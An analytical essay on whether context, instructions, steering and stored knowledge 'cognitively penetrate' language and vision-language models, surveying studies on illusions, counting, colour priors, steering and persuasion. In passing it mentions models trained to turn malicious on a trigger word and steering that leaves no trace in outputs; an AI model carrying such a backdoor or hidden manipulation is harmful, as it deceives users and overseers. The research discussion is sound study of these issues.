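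Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the subject to a conversation, and describes it as a virtual entity with "quasi-beliefs". If the company's software switches to a different model partway through, Chalmers thinks the subject continues, because the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think a second mind replaces the first, because the new model cannot use the old one's keys and values. The new model has to reread the text, and may finish the rhyme with "habit" instead.

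Smolin and Wilder give a reason to distinguish the conversation from the weights. They had two models reason about 30 cases in each area, five times per case, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The weights were the same throughout, so predicting an answer required knowing the conversation as well.

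The widest of the four boundaries includes the tools a model uses and the notes it saves for later sessions. If a notebook can be part of a forgetful prospector's mind, a file that a model relies on in the same way might be part of the model. This boundary would need a limit, however, because a search engine is also a tool, and hardly anyone would count the whole internet as part of the subject.

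The table classifies seven influences under each boundary. An influence is inside if it is part of the subject when it acts on the model's next word.

| Influence | Weights alone | One pass | Model with its whole context | Model with tools and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from training | Inside, but its effects are outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| A developer's instruction | Outside | Outside | Inside once given | Inside once given |
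| A user's claim | Outside | Outside | Inside once given | Inside once given |
| The model's own written reasoning | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| A note saved in an earlier session | Outside | Outside | Outside until it enters the context | Inside |
| A vector added by activation steering | Outside | Inside once added | Inside once added | Inside once added |
| Further training | Makes a different subject | Outside, but its results are inside | Outside, but its results are inside | Outside, but its results are inside |

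A user's claim can be inside the model's boundary without being one of the model's beliefs, just as a letter in your pocket is not one of your beliefs. Tucker's definition requires C1 to be a cognitive state, and the best candidate is the model's representation of what the user said. This representation can penetrate an answer, but the user's intention cannot, for the same reason that the surgeon's intention did not penetrate Willy's seeming. Even if the boundary encloses only one pass, the representation of the claim formed during that pass is inside it, although the text is outside.

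There may be no single correct boundary around the subject. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's identity can be drawn coherently in many ways, including around the instance, the model or the persona (a character such as the helpful assistant). Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously as possible subjects. If each persona is a separate mind, one conversation can contain two subjects, one after the other, and the second starts with access to the first one's thoughts.

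### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model multiplying 37 by 24, for example, might write "37 × 20 = 740", then "37 × 4 = 148", and finally 888. If the subject is a single pass, the 740 leaves the subject as text, and a later pass takes it in just as it takes in the user's question. This causal chain resembles the one from Tucker's desire for light, which ran through a switch. If the subject includes the whole context, the text is part of the subject and the chain stays inside it.

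These verdicts apply Tucker's definition, but the mechanism they rely on is described in published work. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes evidence that models use their own text as external memory. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes written reasoning as hidden computation that the model turns into a public sequence of tokens and can then reuse.

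A person who multiplies 37 by 24 on paper does something similar. She writes down 740 for 37 × 20, stops thinking about it while she works out 37 × 4, and then looks back at the page. If the subject ends at her skin, her earlier belief that 37 × 20 is 740 does not penetrate her final belief by this route, because the route passes outside her body. Yet she has clearly reasoned her way to 888. What she wrote gives her a reason for the next step, much as a neighbour's report gives Ruth a reason to think that the streets are wet. Written reasoning is therefore still reasoning wherever we draw the subject's boundary, though the boundary affects whether it counts as cognitive penetration.

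Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that the comparison with scratch paper is misleading, because a person using scratch paper also remembers some of her work. They imagine someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds her memory resets to what it was when she came in, and she can add only one word to the board before each reset. In their view, a model's written tokens are likewise the only thing that carries its progress from one pass to the next. But Beckmann and Butlin say that the stored keys and values carry far more than the transcript does.

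Levy and colleagues largely agree with Beckmann and Butlin about the mechanism. Levy and colleagues point out that a computer could delete the keys and values and recompute them from the text, so storing them saves time without adding information. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the same model would recompute almost exactly the same states. But Tucker's definition concerns the route an influence actually took, not whether it could have taken another. While the keys and values remain in memory, an early step can affect the answer through them as well as through the words.

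In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin tested this more direct route by itself. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which an AI had come to describe itself as conscious. They edited the keys and values stored for the AI's earlier replies but left the text unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. This suggests that the direct route affects what the model produces. It does not refute Levy and colleagues, because nobody could have recovered the edited numbers from the text.

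Both routes, through the text and through the stored keys and values, leave the subject on the one-pass boundary and stay inside it on the whole-context boundary. A third view includes the keys and values in the subject but not the text, so early steps can penetrate the answer through the keys and values. But companies often move a conversation between servers, and usually rebuild the keys and values from the text when they do. After such a move, the original computation could affect the answer only through the text, so the same reasoning would no longer count as penetration. It would be strange for this to depend on how a company manages its servers, which is a reason to prefer the whole-context boundary.

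The words could also affect the answer without serving as reasons for it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that calculates each number from the earlier ones could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. Its notes would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead anyone else who read them, though the program could still use them. Millière and Buckner mention studies in which models performed better after training on invalid or even nonsensical reasoning. In such cases, writing may help mainly because each extra token gives the model another pass to compute.

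*Understanding LLM Failures* proposes separating these possibilities by comparing a model's answers after its own reasoning with its answers after a slightly corrupted version of that reasoning, and after irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helped just as much, the steps would not be the model's reasons, even though the chain from them to the answer might be internal. If changing 740 to 750 in the reasoning changed the answer to 898, the model would probably be using the number much as a person does.

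A model can also carry reasoning forward by means other than text. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a model generates short thoughts, compresses them into a block of numbers and adds the block to its input for the next stretch of text. If the subject is limited to one pass, this reasoning still leaves the subject whenever it continues into another pass, even though the thoughts themselves never enter the context.

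### Instructions as reasons

A user's claim and a developer's instruction both reach a model as text, but they give it different kinds of reasons. A user's statement that the museum closes at five is evidence about the museum, and the model may form a belief because of it. The instruction "Answer in French" is neither true nor false. It gives the model a reason to act, though it may also suggest that the developer expects French-speaking visitors. Other instructions give both kinds of reason. "Tell visitors that the museum closes at five" gives the model a reason to say so and, if the developer is likely to know, evidence that it is true. An instruction to say that Barcelona is the capital of Spain gives the model a reason to say it but hardly any reason to believe it.

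Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models keep their estimate of a probability separate from the threshold for acting on it. In some questions, the researchers told the model to recommend screening if the patient's chance of kidney disease was at least 20 per cent. In others, they offered it a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not, or specified that missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test. Anyone who wants the best average result should switch from no to yes at 20 per cent in each version, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose switching points they plotted, came closest to the instructed level. A single estimate of the patient's chances predicted its answers, while the instructions changed how high that estimate had to be for a yes. Weaker models often switched only at a higher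 chance when the question was about a bet.

The four criteria for reasoning come from work on people, so applying them to a model takes some interpretation. On the basing criterion, a model told to answer in French does so for a reason if the instruction causes it to in the right way. Being caused by a piece of text is not enough. Beckmann and Butlin mention models that researchers trained to turn malicious whenever a trigger word appeared. The word and an instruction can reach the model by the same path, but the word's meaning gives the model no reason to be malicious.

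Responsiveness is easier to check. A model that follows the instruction should switch to German if the developer asks, and should be able to recognise a good reason to make an exception, such as an emergency involving a visitor who reads only English. The historical criterion also favours the instruction, because the developer gives the model something to read without bypassing its ability to assess it. One worry is that the developer trained the model to follow instructions, but a similar worry applies to people whose parents taught them to do as they were told.

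The taking condition is the most contentious, because it is doubtful that any model takes its reasons to support its conclusions. The less demanding accounts of the condition require only that the step from reasons to conclusion follow a general rule, and Millière and Buckner find some evidence that models can meet this requirement. One network learned to find the value of a variable by following a chain of assignments, such as *a* = 5 and *b* = *a*, using a procedure that did not depend on which variables the chain contained. A model might follow an instruction by a rule of this kind without having any concept of a reason.

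### A state that an engineer adds

Suppose an engineer uses activation steering to make a model represent the museum as closed today. A visitor asks for advice, and the model recommends coming tomorrow. Although the engineer acted from outside, the activations she altered are part of the model's computation. If they amount to a cognitive state, they can serve as C1 in Tucker's definition. On the whole-context boundary, they would then penetrate whatever conclusion leads to the advice, because everything between them and the advice happens inside the subject. On the one-pass boundary, they can penetrate only other states in the same pass. C1 can have any origin under Tucker's definition, which is why the implanted desire for gold also met it.

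Adding a vector may not produce a representation. A random vector might only garble the output, as a blow to the head might. Millière and Buckner say that a representation must carry information about something and that the system must use that information. The engineer would have added her vector whether or not the museum was open, so on this occasion it carries no information about the museum. But a representation can be false on a particular occasion if states of its kind have the function of tracking the truth. Her vector is a plausible candidate for a representation if it produces the same kind of state that a sign on the door would have produced.

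Pylyshyn's semantic criterion does not exclude the influence either, since the advice makes sense if the museum is closed. The criteria for reasoning do exclude the injected state, though not always the steps that follow from it. The state fails the basing criterion because the model does not hold it for a reason. The taking condition does not apply, because the model did not infer that the museum was closed. If the engineer adds the same vector at every token, the state will persist after the visitor sends a photograph of the open doors, so it will fail the responsiveness test. If she adds the vector only once, later text might correct the state. On the historical criterion, the state is not the model's own, because it bypassed the model's ability to read and assess evidence. The step from "closed today" to "come tomorrow" may still be as good as Ruth's reasoning about the bridge.

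Further training makes the historical criterion harder to apply. Beckmann and Butlin point out that some forms of training can add a constant vector *b* to a model's activations. If *b* = *αv*, where *v* is the engineer's vector and *α* its strength, training and steering have the same effect on every pass. They differ only if the subject is the weights alone, since training produces a new set of weights and steering does not. Neither gives the model evidence to assess. So if bypassing the model's capacities disqualifies the steered state, it should also disqualify the trained one, and perhaps everything else the model learned in training.

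This is the objection about upbringing again, and it can be given the same reply. The earliest training doesn't bypass the network's own assessment, because the network can't yet assess anything, whereas later training and steering both act on a model that can. On this version of the historical criterion, an attitude that a company adds late in training would count as external steering, just like the engineer's vector, but the model's early knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain would not.

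## Whether stored knowledge and instructions change what models report seeing

Early in training, a model learns how things usually look, for instance that bananas are yellow and dogs have four legs. Experimenters can then give a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, a picture that contradicts what it has learned. This is the closest counterpart in AI to the question about grey bananas, and in one way it is easier to study, because experimenters can give a model exactly the same image thousands of times and change only the accompanying text. A model has no eyes to move or pupils to widen, so the visual input stays fixed.

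In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder converts the image into image tokens, lists of numbers that represent parts of the picture. The language model then processes these tokens together with the text. Cognitive penetration in the narrow sense requires perceptual experience, and nobody knows whether this processing involves any. But we can ask a similar question without assuming that it does. When a stated fact or stored knowledge affects a model's report, did it change how the model represents the image, and so what it "sees", or only which answer it gives?

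### Twenty-five illusions and eight questions

The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who have measured them. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested whether models' answers persist in the same way. A model might say that one line looks longer only because it has read about the famous figure, so Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 classical illusions, each in three versions. The normal version contains the illusion, and the control version leaves out whatever causes it. In the reversed version of a figure like the Müller-Lyer, the arrowheads favour the other line.

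For each image, Watanabe asked eight kinds of question. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they were:

1. A false fact (the line that the illusion makes look shorter is really slightly longer), followed by the question of which line looks longer.
2. The question of which line looks longer, with nothing added.
3. The same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances.
4. The question of which line is actually longer.
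5. Which line looks longer, given that the picture is an illusion.
6. The same, given that it is an illusion of length.
7. The same, given the name of the illusion.
8. The truth (the lines are equal), followed by the question of which line looks longer.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered these questions in October 2026, both with and without "thinking" (reasoning before answering). Watanabe worded each question three ways and asked each version 16 times per image. This produced 115,200 answers for each of the four combinations of model and thinking mode, or 460,800 in total.

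Simply counting the illusion answers would be misleading. The last question asks which line looks longer "even so", which invites the model to name a line, and a model that names one may just have a habit of saying "top". For the 13 illusions that compare two sides, Watanabe therefore set aside answers such as "same" and calculated

*D* = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming a side

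over the normal and reversed images together. Suppose a model says "top" for 100 normal images, in which the illusion favours the top line, and also for 100 reversed images, in which it favours the bottom line. The model has named the illusion's side 100 times out of 200, so *D* is 0.5. Random guessing also gives 0.5 on average. *D* rises above 0.5 only if the answers tend to switch sides when the arrowheads do, and a value below 0.5 means that they go against the illusion.

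The other 12 illusions come with a yes-or-no question, such as whether some lines look parallel. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusion images. A model that merely recognised the figure would give the same answer to both, so the difference would be zero.

| Setting | Illusion answers when asked what is actually so | Illusion answers after the truth | *D* with nothing added | *D* after the truth | Illusions with an effect due to the picture, after the truth |
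|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Models gave almost no illusion answers when asked about physical fact, but they gave them again when asked about appearance. Only the warning reduced these answers, perhaps because a model can take it as a request for the physical facts; naming the illusion or stating the truth did not. In every setting except Haiku without thinking, the answers also tended to follow the arrowheads and similar features when these were reversed.

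The false statement had less influence than the picture, at least on Sonnet. When Sonnet named a side on control images, it chose the side favoured by the statement in 84 per cent of cases. On illusion images, it usually chose the illusion's side, against the statement. Haiku without thinking did too, but this is weak evidence that the picture influenced it. The illusion's side was always opposite to the one the statement favoured, and Haiku tended to name the opposite side even on control images, apparently because it read "even so" as signalling a contrast.

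For five figures, the models seem to have answered from recognition alone. These were the Fraser spiral (circles that look like a spiral), the Kanizsa triangle (an undrawn triangle suggested by notched discs), the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern (still drawings that seem to move) and, for Haiku only, the rotating snakes. The models gave the illusion answer even to the control images. In the Kanizsa controls, for example, the notches face outwards and suggest no triangle, but the models reported one in 90 to 100 per cent of the images. Sonnet also reported motion in the control version of the snakes. But with thinking, it nearly always named the direction of rotation predicted by the order of light and dark in the illusion images. Recognising the figure would not be enough to reveal that direction.

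Stating the truth therefore did not change what the models reported about appearance, and there is no sign that it changed their "seeing". Asking about facts instead of looks changed their answers, as it would for a person who knows the illusion. These results could mean that a model's vision is as closed to belief as Pylyshyn thought early human vision is. Watanabe warns that the models may instead have learnt how people describe such figures, and that the data cannot distinguish these explanations. A model could detect which way the arrowheads point and infer which line people would call longer, without representing either line as longer. *D* shows that the answer depends on the picture, but it does not show how the picture produces the answer.

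The answers about physical fact have a similar weakness. In the illusion images that compared two sides, the two things were always equal, so a model could answer correctly just by recognising a famous illusion. Only the control images contained real differences. In those images, three of the four settings detected a 10 per cent difference at least 99 per cent of the time, and Haiku without thinking detected it 77 per cent of the time.

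Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered illusions so that they contained real differences. GPT-5 was right about 91.72 per cent of the original figures, but only 4.45 per cent of the altered ones. With the parts that cause the illusion removed, its accuracy fell much less between the original and altered versions, from 96.55 to 52.24 per cent. The first drop is 1.97 times the second, so difficulty seeing the differences explains only part of GPT-5's failure, and the rest seems to come from recalling the usual answer. For one small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the ratio was only 0.13, which suggests that it could hardly make out the differences. Sonnet 5.5 is newer than GPT-5 and might do better, but Watanabe's images cannot show whether it would.

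### Counting the legs of a five-legged puma

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested models on pictures that people find easier than illusions. They altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a leg to a puma, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, and asked the models to count the legs, stripes or rows. The five main models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Across seven kinds of altered picture, they were right 17.05 per cent of the time, and 75.70 per cent of their answers were what one would expect without looking closely, such as four legs for a puma. On animals alone, they were right 2.12 per cent of the time.

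Telling the models to rely only on the image barely helped. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar mistakes. Removing the background helped more, raising average accuracy to 38.14 per cent, perhaps because the models were less likely to recognise the subject. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered their counting accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Vo and colleagues also trained a simple probe on the output of vision encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95.26 per cent accuracy. The output evidently contained information about the extra leg. This is evidence against the idea that the models' knowledge of pumas removed the leg at this first stage, and it suggests that the mistake happens later. But a probe can find information in a form the rest of the model can't use, so this result doesn't show that the language model ever represented five legs.

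Newer models still make these mistakes. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture was normal and the other had an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people's accuracy hardly changed (98.9 and 97.5 per cent). Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on the normal pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on the altered ones. In 77 per cent of all errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number, which would be unlikely if they just counted badly. These pictures differ from those of Vo and colleagues, so the higher average here doesn't show how much models have improved.

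In further tests from the same study, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted improved accuracy by 4.3 points. So did telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Thinking added 3.8 points in the four models tested with it. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) describes a similar limit. Extra views of the relevant evidence help some models, but others keep giving the usual answer.

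Alzahrani and colleagues also measured how much models drew on the image tokens for the parts in question when answering. One model drew on them 35.2 per cent more when it was right than when it was wrong, and another 19.6 per cent more. The researchers conclude that models have the evidence but underuse it. If so, expectation would be changing how the models answer, or the errors would be like those of a person who expects four legs and looks carelessly. But when the researchers forced models to give these tokens more weight, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, even with the best setting for each model. Most of the errors remain unexplained, and some might come from changes in how the models represent the picture.

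### Blue strawberries

The opposite mistake also occurs. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured pictures of everyday things and asked three models two questions about them, such as what colour "this" strawberry is and what colour "most" strawberries are. A model shown a blue strawberry should answer "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second.

All three models were right more than 80 per cent of the time about the colour of "this" object, even when the picture showed it in the wrong colour. They did much worse when asked about "most" objects of that kind. LLaVA-Next's accuracy on those questions fell from 84.17 per cent with a normally coloured picture to 37.91 per cent with a wrongly coloured one. Shown a blue strawberry, the models often said that most strawberries were blue, though they would have answered correctly if shown a normal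 one. This is a plain case of changed answering, because the question was not about the picture. The picture affected what the models said about strawberries in general, which is the reverse of the worry about Jill, that her belief affects what she sees.

When Vo and colleagues asked models about a picture, the models often gave the usual answer instead of the one shown. Golovanevsky and colleagues found the opposite error when they asked what is usual, as models often answered from the picture. These findings can both be true because the tasks differ. The pictures also differ in how easy the evidence is to see. A blue strawberry is blue all over, so its colour is hard to miss, whereas counting a puma's legs requires finding each one and keeping count. In the model of human colour vision that Metzger and colleagues used, memory has more weight when the signal from the eyes is less reliable.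 Something similar would explain why models rely on stored knowledge when the evidence is a single extra leg, but on the picture when it is a large patch of blue. Neither study tested this explanation, but one could make the colour gradually fainter, or the extra leg gradually more conspicuous, and check whether the models' errors change direction.

Model size may matter too. Golovanevsky and colleagues used small models, with about 7 billion weights. Vo and colleagues found that in two families of models, larger ones tended to give the usual answer more often. But in most of the families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models gave it less often, so size alone does not determine which source a model follows.

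### Removing attention heads

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the parts of a model that let it say "red" when shown a blue strawberry. They concentrated on attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Each layer has several heads. At a given token, a head assigns a weight to each of the other tokens it can draw on, collects information from them in proportion to these weights, and adds the result to the activations at the current token. One head might take most of its information from the image tokens that show the strawberry, and another from the word "usually" in the question.

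The researchers showed five small models the same recoloured picture and asked what colour the object was "here" in one run and what colour it was "usually" in another. They then copied the output of one attention head from one run into the other and measured how far the answer moved. Most heads made almost no difference. Between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent had a noticeably larger effect. These were mainly in the second half of the network, and most of them moved the answer towards that of the run they were copied from.

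Lietzow and colleagues then used ablation, which means removing a component to test whether the model needs it. They replaced the output of these influential heads with zeros at the last token, where the model produces its answer, using only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. Removing 8 to 24 heads, depending on the model, changed 68 to 96 per cent of the answers about the usual colour, for example from "red" to "blue". It changed only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers about the colour in the picture. The researchers conclude that these models report the picture by default and need a few particular heads to answer from stored knowledge.

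They repeated the procedure with other oddities, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found nearly all the same heads. As before, removing the heads affected answers from knowledge more (38.1 to 59.3 per cent) than answers from the picture (3.7 to 14.3 per cent), though each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

This is the clearest case of a change in how models answer. The heads act late, at the token where the answer appears, and determine which of two available colours the model gives. Lietzow and colleagues did not intervene at the image tokens and say they may have underestimated what happens there, so their results don't rule out an earlier effect on "seeing". They also say the heads may be responding partly to the difference between the two questions rather than to a conflict between picture and memory. When they varied the picture and kept the question the same, removing the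 identified heads changed 1.8 to 40.6 per cent of answers about the picture, so in some models the default may also depend on particular heads.

The two studies of blue strawberries had conflicting results about timing. Golovanevsky and colleagues converted each layer's activations into a provisional answer and found that "red" often became more probable in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it. Lietzow and colleagues found that information from the picture could determine the answer in earlier layers than stored knowledge could. The methods measure different things, since a word can become more probable in a middle layer without affecting the final answer. Lietzow and colleagues' copying experiments are better evidence about what affects the answer, but they don't show that "red" was absent earlier.

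### Text that changes how a model represents an image

Researchers have to look at the image tokens to show that a model's "seeing" has changed, because its reports are a poor guide. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, for example, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added a concept to a model's activations, and the model sometimes reported seeing the thing in a blank grey image.

The best evidence comes from Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They put the question before the picture so that the text could affect how two models processed the image tokens. Some other models require the picture to come first, which limits this kind of influence. The pictures showed simple coloured shapes, and the questions were about things like how many were red or what was to the left of the blue square.

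From the middle layers on, a probe could detect from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. It did no better than chance when there was no question, or when the text only described the objects. Song and colleagues then extracted a vector for this relevance signal and added it to the representations of objects the question was not about. In a picture with one green shape, adding the vector to a blue cross could make the model count two green shapes. Such changes worked about 60 per cent of the time for counting and nearly always for the other tasks.

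An instruction to focus on shape also strengthened the models' representation of each object's shape, and an instruction to focus on colour did the same for colour. In another test, when the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens partway through the network so that later layers could not alter them, the model's confidence in the right answer fell.

These results do show changed "seeing", because the instruction altered the model's representation of the picture, which affected its answer. If the model's grasp of the question is a cognitive state, and the subject is the model with its whole context, the influence satisfies Tucker's definition. It also fits the looser reading of the semantic criterion, because the content of the question explains which objects and features the model emphasises. But the case resembles that of the berry picker who attends to blue and ignores size. The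 question strengthened features that were in the picture and had little effect on the representation of absent colours and shapes. Philosophers who exclude effects of attention would therefore not count it as penetration.

Jill's case would instead require a belief that adds a feature the picture lacks. Song and colleagues did not test for this, but their method could be used to do so. One could tell a model that a grey square is red before showing it the square, then check whether the square's image tokens shift towards red. If they did, and the shift affected the model's answers, the statement would have changed what the model "sees", much as Jill's belief changes how Jack's face looks to her.

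## Whether outputs or self-reports reveal what moved a model

Checking image tokens requires access to the numbers inside a model. Most people who want to know why a model gave an answer can see only the answer, sometimes the reasoning that came before it, and whatever the model says when they ask. They often can't tell from the answer alone whether a sentence in the context or a vector an engineer added was responsible, because both can change the answer by exactly the same amount.

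### Two routes to the same answer

Eric Bigelow and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared giving a model examples to steering its activations. In one of their tasks, a model labels sentences of financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in its context swap the labels' meanings. The model still uses the ordinary meanings after a few examples but adopts the swapped ones after many. Steering it towards the swapped labels changes how many examples it needs before it adopts them.

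The researchers describe both effects with one equation:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *am* + *γN*^(1 − *α*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model answers in the new way, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that answer. *N* is the number of examples, *m* is the steering strength, and *b* is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. The researchers fitted the constants *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* to the model's answers.

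The equation comes from Bayes' theorem. The log-odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal its log-odds beforehand plus the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Every example with swapped labels is evidence that the labels are swapped. If all examples counted equally, the last term would be *γN*, but earlier work had found that models learn less from each further example, so the researchers used *γN*^(1 − *α*). Steering adds *am* however many examples the model has seen, so they treat it as a change in the model's prior, meaning what it believes before seeing any evidence.

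In Bigelow and colleagues' five main tasks, a model had to say whether it would make a given statement, and the examples and the steering both pushed it towards a personality it would not normally claim. They used up to 128 examples and 33 strengths of steering, fitted the equation at some strengths, and predicted the model's average answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.97 or 0.98 for three other models, including one with 70 billion weights, and 0.96 for the swapped labels. It was 0.87 for traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science.

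Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of using the swapped labels with no examples and no steering. Its log-odds are log(0.02/0.98), or about −3.89. Anything that adds 3.89 brings the log-odds to 0 and the chance to 50 per cent. The table uses invented constants (*a* = 1.556, *γ* = 0.778 and *α* = 0.5).

| Examples | Steering strength | Added by examples | Added by steering | Chance of swapped labels | Chance without the examples | Chance without the steering |
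|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 0 | 3.89 | 0 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.89 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 9 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.56 | 50% | 9% | 17% |

Someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish the last three rows. Someone who can remove the examples and the steering separately can distinguish them, and can also work out that the examples supplied 60 per cent of the change in log-odds in the bottom row. The change in probability can't be divided this way, because in that row steering raises the probability by 33 percentage points with the examples and by 7 without them. Whether two routes add up or interact, as they might for Willy's desire, can therefore depend on the scale used.

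The good fit does not show that steering works only as a prior, because a fixed piece of evidence, such as a colleague's remark that the labels are swapped, would also add a constant to the log-odds. A better test would add examples that count against the hypothesis. In the researchers' model, examples with ordinary labels would undo the effect of the swapped ones, while a steering vector would keep adding the same amount to the log-odds. The researchers did not test this, since all their examples pointed the same way.

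When the steering was very strong, answers to the yes-or-no questions drifted towards an even split, whatever the examples had been. Earlier researchers had seen models become incoherent at such strengths. An even split could therefore mean either that the model is balanced between two hypotheses or that the steering has garbled its processing.

Matching outputs can come from different internal states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under certain practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the activations that steering produces. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) similarly found that popular steering methods do not copy the way prompts act inside a model. Varying the steering vector's strength from token to token came closer. So an investigator who can read the activations might detect steering that leaves no sign in the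 output. But the proof by Mishra and colleagues applies to a model with fixed weights. If a company trained the same constant vector into the model, every prompt would produce the shifted activations.

### A hint from a dog

Text does not always influence a model by giving it reasons. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions with four options. They ran each question hundreds of times with and without a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the answer was, say, C. Each model reasoned before answering. The models chose the suggested option without regard to whether it was right.

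On average, a hint from a given source raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about the same amount whether the model had first given that answer a 10 or a 90 per cent chance. The professor had the most influence, and the dog had about as much as the friend. For two of the models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by an average of at least 2, and an increase of 2 turns a 20 per cent chance into 65 per cent.

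A constant shift can be rational. Suppose a source gives the right answer with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. The source then says C with probability *r* if C is right, and with probability (1 − *r*)/3 if C is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, its hint should add log(3*r*/(1 − *r*)) to the log-odds of C, whatever they were before. A hint from a source that is right 70 per cent of the time should add 1.95. If the source is right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, the hint should add nothing. A hint from a source that does worse than guessing should make C less likely.

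Guo and colleagues therefore told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have increased the shift towards the suggested answer by 5.89, but the shift increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when they were told the source was never right, and they moved slightly towards it (by 0.44) when the prompt described the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead them.

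It is hard to say whether the hint's influence counts as reasoning. The models responded to its content, since they moved away from C when the professor thought the answer was not C. One model wrote out its grounds: "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." That may be enough for reasoning under the taking condition, even though the grounds are silly. But the shift depends far too little on whether the hint is any good, so much of it fails the responsiveness test. The same hint can evidently give a model a reason to change its answer and also move it further than that reason warrants.

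Training might explain the push. The researchers trained a small artificial network to follow hints from two sources, one informative and one useless, and rewarded it equally for following either. The network learned to follow both but followed the informative one more. The researchers could not check whether the language models had learned in a similar way, and larger models may judge sources better.

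### Views that shift as the context grows

Longer contexts offer more opportunities for both kinds of influence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. GPT-5's stated view changed in 54.7 per cent of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and in 72.7 per cent when the other model tried to persuade it by giving it information. Grok 4's stated view changed on 27.2 per cent of political questions after it read long political texts.

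The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a certain tool or action implied a view, as booking a vegan restaurant might. These choices did not always change when the stated views did. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated view in 24.9 per cent of cases but its choices in 40 per cent. When one model tried to persuade another, stated views mostly changed within the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A model's stated views are therefore an imperfect guide to how a conversation has affected it.

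A good argument can legitimately change a model's mind, so the size of these shifts does not show whether reasoning or something else produced them. Comparing persuasive techniques is more useful. GPT-5's rate was 72.7 per cent with information, and fell only to 65.7 per cent with appeals to empathy and 64.4 per cent with appeals to what prominent people think. The open model GPT-OSS-120B's rate was 24.4 per cent for all three. These results suggest that the kind of reason offered made little difference, but a persuader who appeals to empathy may also give arguments, so the techniques probably overlapped.

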